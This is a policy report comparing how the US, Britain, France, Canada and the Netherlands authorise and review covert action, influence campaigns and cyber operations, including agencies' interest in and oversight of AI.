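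Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, formerly Twitter, most created in the summer of 2020. Many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them. The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden. Nobody has established how many people the messages persuaded or whether anyone died because of them.

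At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected that a health emergency was the wrong time for such a campaign. Their objections might once have stopped it, because commanders generally needed the department's agreement for influence work outside war zones. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which allowed commanders to bypass the department. State Department members had been among the most useful critics on the 303 and 40 Committees, and Esper's order removed much of the department's check on the military without abolishing any committee.

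Congress had also helped, through the defence act it passed in December 2019. The act affirmed that the military could conduct clandestine operations "in the information environment", even away from active hostilities, and declared them a traditional military activity. It required only quarterly briefings to the defence committees. This came close to reversing the Senate intelligence committee's 1990 position that concealed attempts to sway foreign opinion needed a finding.

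Outsiders did more than any review body to end the campaign. Facebook executives recognised the fake accounts and complained to the Pentagon in 2020, and later to the Biden White House. The White House ordered the anti-vaccine messages to stop in the spring of 2021. A later internal review criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for failing to hide the origin of the accounts properly, and found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. In early 2024 General Dynamics IT won a contract worth up to $493 million to continue providing influence services to the military.

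When Reuters first published the story, a Pentagon spokeswoman defended using social media to counter "malign influence" and pointed to China's own disinformation. But in a letter to the Philippine government that month, the department admitted to "missteps", said it had ended its messages about vaccines by August 2021, and claimed to have greatly improved its oversight of information operations. It described the improvement only in general terms and did not say that the State Department had regained its power to object.

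### The military's interest in AI for influence work

Since then parts of the military have looked for ways to automate such campaigns. In October 2024 The Intercept published a procurement document in which Joint Special Operations Command asked for technology to create convincing online personas, with photographs, video and audio of people who do not exist. The next year The Intercept reported on a similar document from Special Operations Command, which wanted AI agents to increase the scale of its influence operations abroad and to suppress opposing arguments. Neither document shows that anyone has used such technology in an operation.

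If the CIA ran a network of AI personas to turn a foreign public against its government, the president would have to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight would normally read it before the operation began. The secretary of defense could approve the same network if a military command ran it as a clandestine information operation, and the defence committees might first hear about it at their next quarterly briefing. The vaccine campaign lasted more than a year, long enough for several of these briefings, but an automated campaign could start, reach millions of people and end between one briefing and the next.

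## Britain and France: covert action approved by ministers

Since 1945 British ministers have decided on their country's more sensitive covert operations, and for most of the Cold War nobody outside the government reviewed those decisions. Until 1992 the government did not acknowledge in peacetime that MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, existed. A 1994 law introduced outside review of the agency's operations abroad. France had no outside review when its foreign intelligence service sank a protest ship in 1985, and its parliament is still not allowed to examine ongoing operations.

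### The Foreign Office and its committees

During the Second World War, Britain ran sabotage and resistance work through the Special Operations Executive. When the government dissolved it, MI6 absorbed its remnants, and the Foreign Office gained a veto over such operations in peacetime. *The Pinprick Approach* (Cormac, 2014) reports that the military chiefs feared the Foreign Office would use its veto "rather drastically".

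The Russia Committee, which coordinated policy on the Soviet Union under a Foreign Office chairman, was the first committee to consider covert action against the Soviet bloc. In December 1949 the government created a more specialised and much more secret body, the Official Committee on Communism (Overseas), or AC(O). Its members were a handful of senior people from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Chiefs of Staff and MI6, and it met at least monthly in 1950. Above it sat a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, Clement Attlee.

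The AC(O) asked British missions abroad for ideas, considered the schemes and sent those it liked to the ministers. If they approved, the AC(O) assigned the work to departments. The American Special Group could approve most operations itself and decide which to take to the president, whereas the AC(O) could only recommend. Everyone on both British committees belonged to the government, and secrecy kept out even some interested departments. British officials told the US State Department about the AC(O) in February 1950, well before they told the Colonial Office.

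### Albania and the "pinpricks"

In November 1948 the Russia Committee discussed how to start a civil war behind the Iron Curtain. Its members agreed that Britain should try to free the countries of the Soviet bloc "by any means short of war". They chose Albania as the target, partly because Yugoslavia's break with Moscow had cut Albania off from the rest of the bloc. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, supported "any suitable means" of harassing the Albanian regime, and Attlee wanted to bribe important Albanians. MI6 worked out the details and landed the first trained exiles by sea in October 1949. Albanian forces killed several of them, and no general uprising followed.

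Foreign Office and military officials picked Albania as the target, ministers endorsed the aim, and MI6 planned the operation. Nobody outside MI6 seems to have tested whether the plan would work. Officials later conceded that the operation had lacked thorough planning and scrutiny. Policy was also contradictory. In June 1949 a cabinet committee recorded that Britain did not permit "any subversive activities" in the Iron Curtain countries, months after Attlee and Bevin had backed the Albanian scheme.

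The AC(O) was more careful. In February 1950 it endorsed what Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, apparently called "pinpricks", small operations meant to make the Soviet satellites a burden to Moscow without provoking a war. When members discussed sabotaging Czechoslovak factories, Patrick Reilly, a Foreign Office official who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, objected that this would probably lead to "savage reprisals", and the idea went no further. Menzies had also put assassination on an earlier list of options, but Cormac, in *(W)Archives*, found that this was dropped too. The remaining proposals included making Soviet security police suspect senior East German police officers of disloyalty. Attlee's committee received the proposals in mid-December 1950 and approved them within a week.

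This procedure was better than the one for Albania because officials had to write down the limits of each scheme before ministers decided on it. Cormac could not tell how far the planned campaign against Czechoslovakia's economy went. MI6's files remain closed, as the University of Nottingham's *Centre for the Study of Subversion, Unconventional Interventions and Terrorism* notes on its page about his research, so historians study MI6 mostly through the papers of other departments.

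A committee could also exist without making the decisions. Cormac writes that more than once in the 1950s and 1960s, diplomats invited the military onto "fake committees merely to shut them up" and then decided matters elsewhere.

By the 1960s a successor, the Joint Action Committee, was coordinating covert action, but departments could still pursue conflicting policies. Between 1962 and 1965 Britain secretly helped royalists in Yemen fight a republican government that Egypt supported. Jones writes in *Britain and the Yemen Civil War 1962-1965* that the government gave "quasi approval" to the use of mercenaries there, and attributes this largely to disagreement between the Colonial Office and the Foreign Office. Partial approval of this kind makes involvement easier to deny, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for what the mercenaries do.

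Cormac, Goodman and Holman argue in *A modern-day requirement for co-ordinated covert action* that Whitehall has since lost the lessons of these committees because of secrecy. Cormac (2017) describes present British covert action as smaller and less provocative than in the early Cold War, with an emphasis on "disruption".

### Section 7: permission from a minister

The main legal control on British covert action is section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which newspapers call the James Bond clause. If a Secretary of State, normally the Foreign Secretary, authorises an act outside the British Isles, the person who does it is not liable under British criminal or civil law. The section covers MI6 and GCHQ, the agency for electronic intelligence and cyber operations. It does not protect anyone from the law of the country where they act.

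Before signing, the minister must be satisfied on three points:

- the acts will be necessary for the agency to carry out its legal functions
- arrangements are in force to ensure that officers do nothing beyond what is necessary, and that the nature and likely consequences of what they do are reasonable for the purpose
- the agency has satisfactory arrangements to control the information it obtains and discloses

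An authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case a senior official may sign with the minister's express permission, but that authorisation lasts only a few days. An authorisation can cover one act, a type of act or a whole operation, so counting signatures would give little idea of how many operations there were.

American law requires a presidential finding when the government intends to hide its role. Under Section 7, the need for a minister's approval depends on whether an officer might need protection from British law. An officer who breaks into an office abroad or bribes a foreign official would normally need it. Spreading a true but embarrassing story under a false name might break no British law, and then the statute would not require anyone to ask a minister. The agency may well ask anyway, as a matter of policy, because the Foreign Secretary will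 have to deal with the consequences if the operation leaks. But such a policy is much easier to change than a statute, and the public cannot see it.

### The Commissioner's review

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge or former judge, reviews how ministers and agencies use section 7. The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, but removing one early takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as a criminal conviction. That makes the office far more independent than any of the bodies that vetted operations in the Cold War.

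For the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, such as tapping a suspect's telephone, a judge from the Commissioner's office must approve the minister's decision before a warrant takes effect. Section 7 authorisations, which cover many kinds of secret action abroad, do not need a judge's approval. The Commissioner cannot veto them in advance, but examines them afterwards by inspecting papers at the agencies and the Foreign Office.

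The most recent published figures are for 2024 and appear in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Staff at the Commissioner's office (IPCO) carried out 393 inspections across about 600 public authorities, and its judges refused 13 applications. The report's main table of authorisations lists 436 for interfering with property under section 5 of the 1994 act but has no line for section 7. MI6 reported nine section 7 errors in 2023 and none in 2024, and GCHQ reported none in either year. These error counts are only partly reassuring, because agencies themselves report most of the errors that the Commissioner learns about.

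The report's most important finding is that the Foreign Office refused to give inspectors documents they had asked for. In November 2023 inspectors at the department noticed that some section 7 applications referred to assessments they had not seen, and asked for those assessments. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary, David Cameron, upheld the refusal on the ground that the documents fell outside the Commissioner's remit. His officials thought a summary of his conclusions "struck the right balance".

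No public authority had ever refused the Commissioner a document before. Sir Brian Leveson, who then held the post, concluded that the minister had misunderstood the law. He sent the new Foreign Secretary a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and received the papers in September 2024. The members of the 40 Committee had no such power, but even with it Leveson took ten months to get the papers, longer than a section 7 authorisation lasts. He knew to ask for the assessments only because the applications mentioned them by name.

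The Commissioner's budget comes from the Home Secretary, whose warrants he reviews. The budget fell by about 4 percent to £15.31 million for 2025/26, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

### What Parliament's committee may examine

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the Houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. Members regularly read highly classified material. The committee can investigate the policy, spending and administration of MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some intelligence units in government departments.

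Its access to operations is much narrower. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee may consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agency volunteers the information. So the committee has no right to examine a covert action in progress. A minister can also withhold sensitive information from it on national security grounds, whereas Canada gives its expert reviewers a legal right to nearly all of the agencies' files. The committee must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it, and the prime minister can require the committee to leave out damaging passages.

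### The inquiry into detainees and rendition

These limits affected the committee's investigation of how British agencies treated prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2018 it published two reports, *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* and a companion on current practice. Rendition means moving a prisoner to another country outside normal legal procedures. The committee found:

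- 13 incidents in which British personnel saw others mistreating a detainee
- 232 cases in which they went on supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment
- 28 cases in which agencies suggested, planned or agreed to renditions that others proposed
- three cases in which MI6 or MI5 paid, or offered to pay, part of the cost of a rendition

The committee got this far mainly because it could read about 40,000 original documents. It also wanted to question officers who had first-hand knowledge of the events, but Theresa May's government refused. The committee decided that the government's conditions made an authoritative inquiry impossible, so it stopped taking evidence and published what it had. It was left to count what the files recorded, without being able to ask the people involved why they had carried on or what their superiors had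 told them.

A rendition in 2004 also shows how section 7 can fail. MI6 helped other governments send Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Muammar Gaddafi, and his pregnant wife to Libya, where Belhaj said he was tortured. In 2016 the Crown Prosecution Service decided not to charge a senior British officer over the rendition. It said there was evidence that he had sought political authority for some of his actions, but not through a formal written process. The law provided for a signed authorisation but could not make an officer apply for one. As with Track II in Chile, investigators had to reconstruct who had agreed to what.

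The government apologised to the couple in May 2018 and rejected calls for a new inquiry led by a judge, but it rewrote its guidance on detainees. IPCO records that the prime minister published the new policy, called the Principles, in 2019 and directed the Commissioner to oversee it. Officers must now assess the risk that a detainee will suffer torture or other unacceptable treatment before they share intelligence or questions with the people holding him. In 2024, IPCO found four cases in which agencies or police had applied the Principles incorrectly, and judged all four minor. The inquiry therefore led to a lasting system of follow-up, run by the Commissioner rather than the committee.

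### A watchdog employed by the department it watches

The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This made some sense in 1994, when the committee oversaw only the three agencies. In 2013 Parliament added two Cabinet Office units to its remit, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. Since then the committee has overseen part of the department that controls its staff and budget. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives figures for what followed.

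| | Around 2013 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff (full-time equivalent) | 15.1 | 9 |
| Committee budget | £1.84 million | £1.363 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | just over 100 | more than 233 |

The committee reported that its problems had "at times" left it unable to perform its statutory functions, and accused the Cabinet Office of "continued interference" in its office. It wants a separate office linked to Parliament, which would probably require a change in the law. It also complained that the government had moved security work into departments such as Business and Trade without updating the 2013 memorandum that lists what the committee may oversee. Other parliamentary committees cover those departments but are not equipped to handle the secret material. After Parliament dissolved in May 2024,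 the committee was not re-established until 16 December.

The loss of two-fifths of the staff while the agencies' spending rose by £3 billion a year is hard to explain as ordinary thrift. Some of these complaints are about money, which every public body would like more of, but the objection to Cabinet Office control would stand even if the budget were generous.

The government has mostly given brief, polite replies to the committee's complaints. The committee had complained publicly for some years, and its December 2023 annual report raised the concern that there was "a concerted effort" to undermine its scrutiny. It repeated its case in a statement on 1 May 2025, and officials confirmed in writing on 13 May that it could have 15 more posts. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government would formally respond to the statement, Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Intelligence and Security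 Committee*, answered for the Cabinet Office that it was "engaging constructively". In December, Starmer (2025), in *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, welcomed the committee's "independent and important oversight" in a four-sentence statement that did not address its complaints. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) referred to "first signs of action".

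The argument continued in February 2026, when Lewis, the committee's former chairman, told the House of Commons that he could vouch for the committee's worries about the department's "dominant role" in its affairs (*Cabinet Office*, 2026). Asked in April about independent resources and the memorandum, Jarvis replied that officials engaged "routinely and constructively" with the committee (*Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026).

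### The National Cyber Force and AI

The National Cyber Force, which the government announced in 2020, runs most of Britain's covert operations in cyberspace. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and MI6, and it answers to both the Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, a paper the force published in 2023, says it has disrupted terrorist groups and countered disinformation by foreign states. Some of its work is covert action in the full sense, because it also tries to change how opponents think and behave, for instance by making them distrust their own information. The paper calls this the "doctrine of cognitive effect".

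The force has no law of its own. If it breaks into a device to collect information, it will often need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judge. Those warrants are for obtaining information, so an operation to disable a server abroad or confuse the people using it would more likely proceed under section 7, with authorisation from a minister but not a judge. The same team could therefore need a judge's approval to read a hostile group's messages but not to wreck its network. American law divides cyber operations according to whether the military or an intelligence agency runs them, a problem Britain largely avoids by putting both in one force under two ministers.

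The Foreign and Defence Secretaries added the force to the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit by letter in April 2020. The committee receives quarterly reports that cover the force, but still cannot demand to see a current operation.

The Commissioner has begun to prepare for AI. In March 2025 IPCO (2025) published a "Scope of Interest in AI" for its inspectors. It covers AI that agencies use to prepare applications for surveillance powers, to carry out authorised activity, or to analyse, store or delete the data they obtain. Ordinary commercial software with AI features counts too. The main concern is that AI could let an agency investigate many more people or intrude further into their lives. A month later IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, a group of outside scientists and engineers, published a guide to judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for a task. Panel members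 have also joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which gives the Commissioner some technical advice from outside the agencies.

This work is useful for surveillance but less suited to covert action. IPCO (2025) says it is interested in AI in the context of investigatory powers, particularly where it affects privacy. A model that writes thousands of messages for a foreign audience may not involve anyone's private data. If the operation had a section 7 authorisation, inspectors could still examine it and ask what the AI system did. If the messages broke no British law and nobody had sought an authorisation, inspectors might never hear of the operation.

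### France and the Rainbow Warrior

On 10 July 1985 agents of the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, blew two holes in the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, New Zealand, and Fernando Pereira, a photographer, drowned. The ship belonged to the environmental group Greenpeace, which planned to use it to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

Very few people had made the decision. Charles Hernu, the defence minister, asked Admiral Pierre Lacoste, the DGSE's director, to plan a way to stop the protests. In an account written in 1986, which *Le Monde* published in 2005, Lacoste said that he asked President François Mitterrand on 15 May 1985 for permission to "neutralise" the ship. He said that Mitterrand agreed and that they did not discuss details. The president's military chief of staff released the money from secret funds. Mitterrand never publicly confirmed that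 he gave permission, and Lacoste had an interest in showing that he had followed orders. Still, it would be strange for the DGSE to carry out an operation this risky without the president's consent.

Nobody in this chain had to consult the foreign ministry, a committee or parliament. In Britain, the diplomats on the AC(O) would almost certainly have asked what would happen if a friendly country's police caught the agents. Within two days, New Zealand's police detained two of the agents, who were travelling on false Swiss passports.

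In August the government asked Bernard Tricot, a respected senior official who had worked for Charles de Gaulle, to investigate. Less than three weeks later, he reported that the DGSE had sent agents to New Zealand only to watch Greenpeace, and that he had found no reason to think anyone had ordered them to sink the ship. Tricot relied heavily on what the officers and their superiors told him, and he publicly admitted that they might have deceived him. His inquiry was independent in that he had played no part in the operation, but it gave him no way to check their story.

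*Le Monde* did more to establish the truth when it reported on 17 September that another team of French agents had placed the mines. Hernu resigned three days later, the government dismissed Lacoste, and on 22 September Prime Minister Laurent Fabius admitted that DGSE agents had sunk the ship on orders. Two agents pleaded guilty to manslaughter in New Zealand that November.

The scandal did not lead to parliamentary oversight of the service. France waited until 2007 to create a parliamentary delegation on intelligence, with four members from each chamber. A law of 2013 strengthened it and gave it the formal task of overseeing the government's intelligence work. It can question ministers and the heads of the services, and it receives reports and some documents. By law, though, the information it receives may not concern:

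- operations under way
- the government's instructions about those operations
- the services' operational procedures and methods
- exchanges with foreign services

The first exclusion has a constitutional basis. In 2001 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that parliament could not intervene in operations in progress. Under today's rules, the delegation would therefore have had no right to learn of the plan to bomb the *Rainbow Warrior* before the mines went off. It could have asked about the sinking afterwards, but the service could still have withheld its methods.

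Some members of the delegation also sit on a commission that audits the secret funds, where they can ask for receipts and other spending records. They might therefore find a payment like the one in 1985 in the accounts, even if ministers had said nothing about the operation.

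## Canada: outside review of covert cyber operations and AI

Unlike the French delegation, Canada's main review body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), can examine ongoing operations and read nearly any government file on them. NSIRA has twice reviewed the cyber operations of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency, and in October 2025 it began a review of how the security agencies use AI. But NSIRA cannot stop an operation, and the one independent official who can block some of CSE's work has no authority over its cyber operations.

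### What the 2019 Act allows

CSE gained the power to run its own cyber operations on 1 August 2019, under the *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019). Defensive operations help protect the computer systems of federal institutions, or other systems that the defence minister has designated as important. Active operations need not protect anything, and CSE may use them to "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with" the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, states, organisations or terrorist groups, as long as these relate to international affairs, defence or security.

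Either kind of operation can involve breaking into foreign networks and altering or deleting what is there. The Act also lets the minister authorise anything "reasonably necessary to maintain the covert nature of the activity". If CSE changes what a foreign group intends or can do while hiding Canada's role, it is carrying out covert action, although the Act calls it a cyber operation. In one active operation, CSE disrupted foreign criminals to keep fentanyl and its ingredients from reaching Canada, according to heise online's *Intelligence Report in Canada*.

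Under the Act, CSE may not direct an operation at Canadians, at anyone in Canada or at any part of the global network that is in Canada. It must not cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, or wilfully try to "obstruct, pervert or defeat the course of justice or democracy". This wording has no geographical limit, unlike the American ban on covert influence, which protects only politics inside the United States. It therefore probably prohibits tampering with a foreign vote count. It is less clear whether it prohibits using fake local accounts to praise one candidate, since CSE could argue that persuading voters does not defeat democracy.

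CSE's chief must apply in writing for authorisation from the defence minister, who must decide personally. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that the activity is reasonable and proportionate, and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective another way. The defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister before authorising defensive operations, but needs the foreign minister's request or consent for active ones. This amounts to a veto over active operations, much like the one American diplomats had over military influence campaigns until 2019.

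An authorisation lasts at most a year. Like a British section 7 authorisation, it protects the people who act under it from criminal and civil liability, and it can cover whole classes of activity. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada releases its 2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports 13 authorisations for the year, four of them for foreign cyber operations.

This process does not cover every Canadian cyber operation. When CSE helps the police, the security agencies or the armed forces, it works under their legal powers and limits instead. The armed forces can also conduct their own cyber operations during a mission. A witness told members of Parliament that the government or the Cabinet authorises those operations, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

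### Why the Intelligence Commissioner has no say

The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves or rejects some of the authorisations that ministers give CSE and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). If the defence minister authorises CSE to collect foreign intelligence, or to protect networks by reading the traffic on them, the authorisation normally takes effect only once the commissioner has approved it in writing. He reviews whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Commissioner Simon Noël received 14 authorisations in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part.

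The Act does not give him this power over cyber operations. The reason seems to be privacy. Collecting intelligence can capture the communications of Canadians, and much of what the minister must establish before authorising it concerns how CSE will handle their information. An authorisation for a cyber operation does not by itself allow CSE to collect information. CSE needs a separate authorisation for that, which the commissioner normally has to approve.

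CSE has pointed out to NSIRA that the commissioner has some insight into its cyber operations, because he assesses whether it is reasonable to use the collected information for them. But he does not judge the operations themselves. As in Britain, the agency needs outside approval to copy the files on a foreign server, but not to erase them. That makes sense if only Canadians need protection. It does not protect the foreigners who depend on the server, or Canada's relations with the country where the server is located, which the law leaves to the two ministers.

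### What NSIRA can see and do

Parliament created NSIRA in 2019. Earlier watchdogs could each review only one agency and could not share classified information with one another, so none could follow an operation from one department into the next. According to the *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2022* (2023), NSIRA can review anything CSIS or CSE does, and the national security work of every other federal department. The government appoints its members for up to five years, after the prime minister consults the party leaders in Parliament.

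In 2022, NSIRA expanded its Technology Directorate, a team of technical experts and experienced reviewers supported by academic researchers.

The law entitles NSIRA to all information departments hold, including classified and legally privileged documents, with the sole exception of Cabinet confidences, the papers that would reveal ministers' private deliberations. This exception matters most when ministers are at fault. Reviewers could read an agency's plans and its records of what it did, but perhaps not the discussion in which the Cabinet told it to act. This is less of a problem for CSE's operations than for the armed forces' own, because a named minister has to sign an authorisation for CSE's.

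NSIRA receives a report on each set of operations. After an authorisation expires, CSE's chief has 90 days to report the outcome to the defence minister, who must give NSIRA a copy. If an operation took place in the first week of a year-long authorisation, that report could arrive almost 15 months later. The minister must also notify NSIRA of any significant change in the facts on which the authorisation was based.

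NSIRA can make findings and recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. If it thinks an activity may have broken the law, it must send a special report to the responsible minister, who then decides what to do. It sent one in December 2022 about a Canadian Armed Forces operation that involved human sources.

### The first review: how operations get approved

NSIRA reviewed the approval process first and left the operations for later. Its review, *Communications Security Establishment's Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, covers the period up to 24 August 2020, when the first authorisations expired. The reviewers read the two authorisations, the applications for them, internal policies and plans, and correspondence between CSE and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They acknowledged that they had not independently verified the information CSE gave them.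 paNOW's *Spy watchdog warns of 'significant legal risks' if cyberops breach international law* (2024) shows that the public could not read the review until April 2024, more than three and a half years after the period it covers.

Its main finding was that the authorisations were too broad. They usually described the target only as a "foreign actor". One permitted activity was interfering with elements of the global information infrastructure, which NSIRA observed could cover almost anything CSE did in cyberspace. The applications, which did not bind CSE, gave more detail about techniques, but only as examples. The reviewers doubted that a minister could judge from such papers whether an operation was proportionate. They also found that the conditions for assessing foreign policy risk relied too much on whether anyone could trace an operation to Canada, even though an untraceable operation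 can still be bad policy.

Global Affairs had five business days to assess the foreign policy risk of each operation, and its assessment was only advisory. CSE sometimes left out details the department needed, and some important information appeared only in a later planning document that more junior managers approved.

NSIRA doubted that the minister could authorise a breach of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Canadian law automatically includes these rules unless legislation conflicts with them. The Act allows operations "despite any other Act of Parliament or of any foreign state", but does not mention international law. When Parliament changed the law on CSIS in 2015, it used much wider wording, letting judges authorise activities abroad "without regard to any other law". Both authorisations included a promise that CSE would comply with international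 law, but officials had not worked out which obligations to test an operation against. In the assessments that NSIRA read, Global Affairs declared the operations lawful without giving reasons.

The government replied to nine recommendations.

| NSIRA's recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Define activities, techniques and targets more precisely | Accepted |
| Assess all relevant foreign policy risks | Accepted |
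| Consult other departments about active operations | Accepted in principle |
| Set a threshold between active and "pre-emptive" defensive operations | Refused |
| Tell the minister that CSE may also collect information during an operation | Accepted |
| Put all relevant information in every plan and in what Global Affairs sees | Refused |
| Train staff in the legal limits | Accepted, but CSE would only "consider" a tailored course |
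| Set out the relevant international law and assess each operation against it | Partly accepted |
| Share new information about risks | Accepted |

The refusal to set a threshold is the hardest to defend. If CSE classifies an operation as defensive, it no longer needs the foreign minister's consent, so the minister cannot veto it. CSE and Global Affairs replied that the Act does not provide for pre-emptive defensive operations and that CSE does not conduct them. But according to a CSE briefing reproduced in NSIRA's review, the agency can start a defensive operation "proactively to prevent a cyber threat". CSE explained that a threat must be credible but need not have reached the protected system. That rule is reasonable, but it leaves CSE to decide when a threat is credible enough.

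The reply on international law was better. Global Affairs lawyers now write an assessment of each operation, and Canada has published its view of how international law applies in cyberspace. The department declined to analyse hypothetical operations in advance, saying that governments do not normally do this.

### The second review: the operations themselves

NSIRA completed its second review in 2022, this time examining actual operations, four of them in depth, and including the roles of CSIS, the federal police and the armed forces. NSIRA's *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)'s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* found the operations it reviewed lawful. It also found that CSE's applications still lacked key information that the minister needed, such as how an operation could lead to intelligence collection under a separate authorisation. NSIRA noted that ministers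 have to supervise cyber operations more closely because the Intelligence Commissioner does not approve them.

The reviewers now recommended that CSE stop making "generic" applications and submit one for each operation. CSE and Global Affairs refused. They argued that the authorisations dealt with well-defined threats, and that CSE had to be able to act against people whose identity or location it did not know when it applied. They also said they had put more detail into the 2021 and 2022 applications. CSE does sometimes need to act quickly, but that does not explain why it could not submit a separate application for a slower operation against a known target.

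They also refused to let Global Affairs develop its own ability to assess the risks of CSE's techniques. In their view, each side should trust the other's expertise, and CSE would share technical information whenever it might affect foreign policy. CSE therefore decides when its techniques have diplomatic consequences. Global Affairs is in much the same position as the American officials on the 303 Committee, who had to judge proposals using the CIA's own estimates.

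CSE accepted the other five recommendations, two of them only in principle. One of those two was to keep refining the distinction between active and defensive operations, a milder version of a recommendation CSE had refused after the first review. NSIRA's follow-up led to improvements, mostly in paperwork and legal advice, but it did not persuade the government to give up any of CSE's freedom to act under a broad approval.

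### The review of AI

In August 2024 a federal advisory group on transparency called on the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of how they used AI and planned to use it. It also wanted Parliament to amend a pending bill to provide for oversight of that use, according to Lethbridge News Now's *National security agencies should detail how they're using AI* (2024). The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. CSIS and CSE agreed that transparency mattered but said their work limited what they could disclose, CJME reported. Known uses range from translating documents to detecting malicious software, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

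NSIRA can examine more than what the agencies choose to publish. On 27 October 2025 its chair, Marie Deschamps, notified the prime minister and 12 other ministers that it had begun a review of AI in national security and intelligence work. Copies went to the heads of CSE, CSIS and the armed forces, and to bodies such as the food inspection agency and the nuclear regulator. Deschamps (2025) explained in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that the reviewers would examine how departments define, use and govern AI. They could ask for documents, interviews, surveys and access to systems, and might independently inspect some of the systems.

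That last possibility is the most important for covert use, because inspectors could read a system's log for themselves, if one exists. When NSIRA reviewed how border officers used airline data to pick out risky passengers, it found that the border agency had not documented its choices well enough for anyone to verify that they were all lawful (summarised in NSIRA's 2022 report). An AI system could make many more such choices and leave just as little for an inspector to check.

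Deschamps described the review as a baseline to guide later ones, so it may not examine any one operation in depth. By late 2026 NSIRA had not published its findings. NSIRA's *Departmental Plan* for 2026–27 makes finishing important reviews on time a priority. If the AI review takes as long to reach the public as the first cyber review did, the systems it describes will probably be out of date.

CSE's broad authorisations would also matter more if CSE used AI agents. A minister who approves interference with a "foreign actor" has not chosen the target or the technique, and an agent might choose both. The Act requires each authorisation to specify which people, or classes of people, may carry out the work. The authorisations that NSIRA read also required those people to show that they understood the legal limits. An officer could meet that condition and then start an agent that took many steps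 nobody had checked.

NSIRA compares methods with other countries' watchdogs, including through the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a group of reviewers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. NSIRA's powers cover only Canadian departments, so if CSE used a model run by an allied agency, it could ask for CSE's records but would have no right to the ally's.

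### The Dutch alternative

In the Netherlands, an outside body can block intelligence gathering in advance, though it does not rule on covert action. Under the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, a minister's permission to hack a computer or intercept communications must normally go to the TIB, a committee of three, at least two of them former judges. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, it lapses. A temporary 2024 law relaxed this requirement for investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes and moved some of the checking to a second body, the CTIVD, which can order the services to stop while an operation is under way. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Canada could give its Intelligence Commissioner a similar power over cyber operations, but the TIB judges only whether an intrusion is lawful and has no experience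 of deciding whether sabotage or propaganda is wise.

The CTIVD has also examined automated data analysis, again in intelligence gathering. *Automated OSINT* (2022) covers commercial tools that Dutch intelligence officers use to search the internet and other data sources automatically. The CTIVD found that the tools gave officers access to vast amounts of personal data, some of it leaked, and that the law did not provide adequate safeguards for such searches. The law had treated looking something up in an open source as a minor intrusion, which made sense when an officer did it by hand.

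## US rules for AI in national security agencies, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no outside reviewer with powers like NSIRA's. It controls its national security agencies' use of AI mainly through presidential orders, which can change quickly. President Biden set out detailed rules in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded them in June 2026 and ordered new ones. Both presidents relied on the agencies to judge their own uses of AI. Presidential orders can't change the law on covert action, so the CIA still needs a presidential finding for covert influence work that uses AI.

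### The rules of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, which directed agencies to adopt AI quickly and to control its risks. Most of the controls were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered agencies' use of AI as part of a national security system, which US law defines roughly as a government computer system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

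The framework barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- track or target people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- detect people's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason
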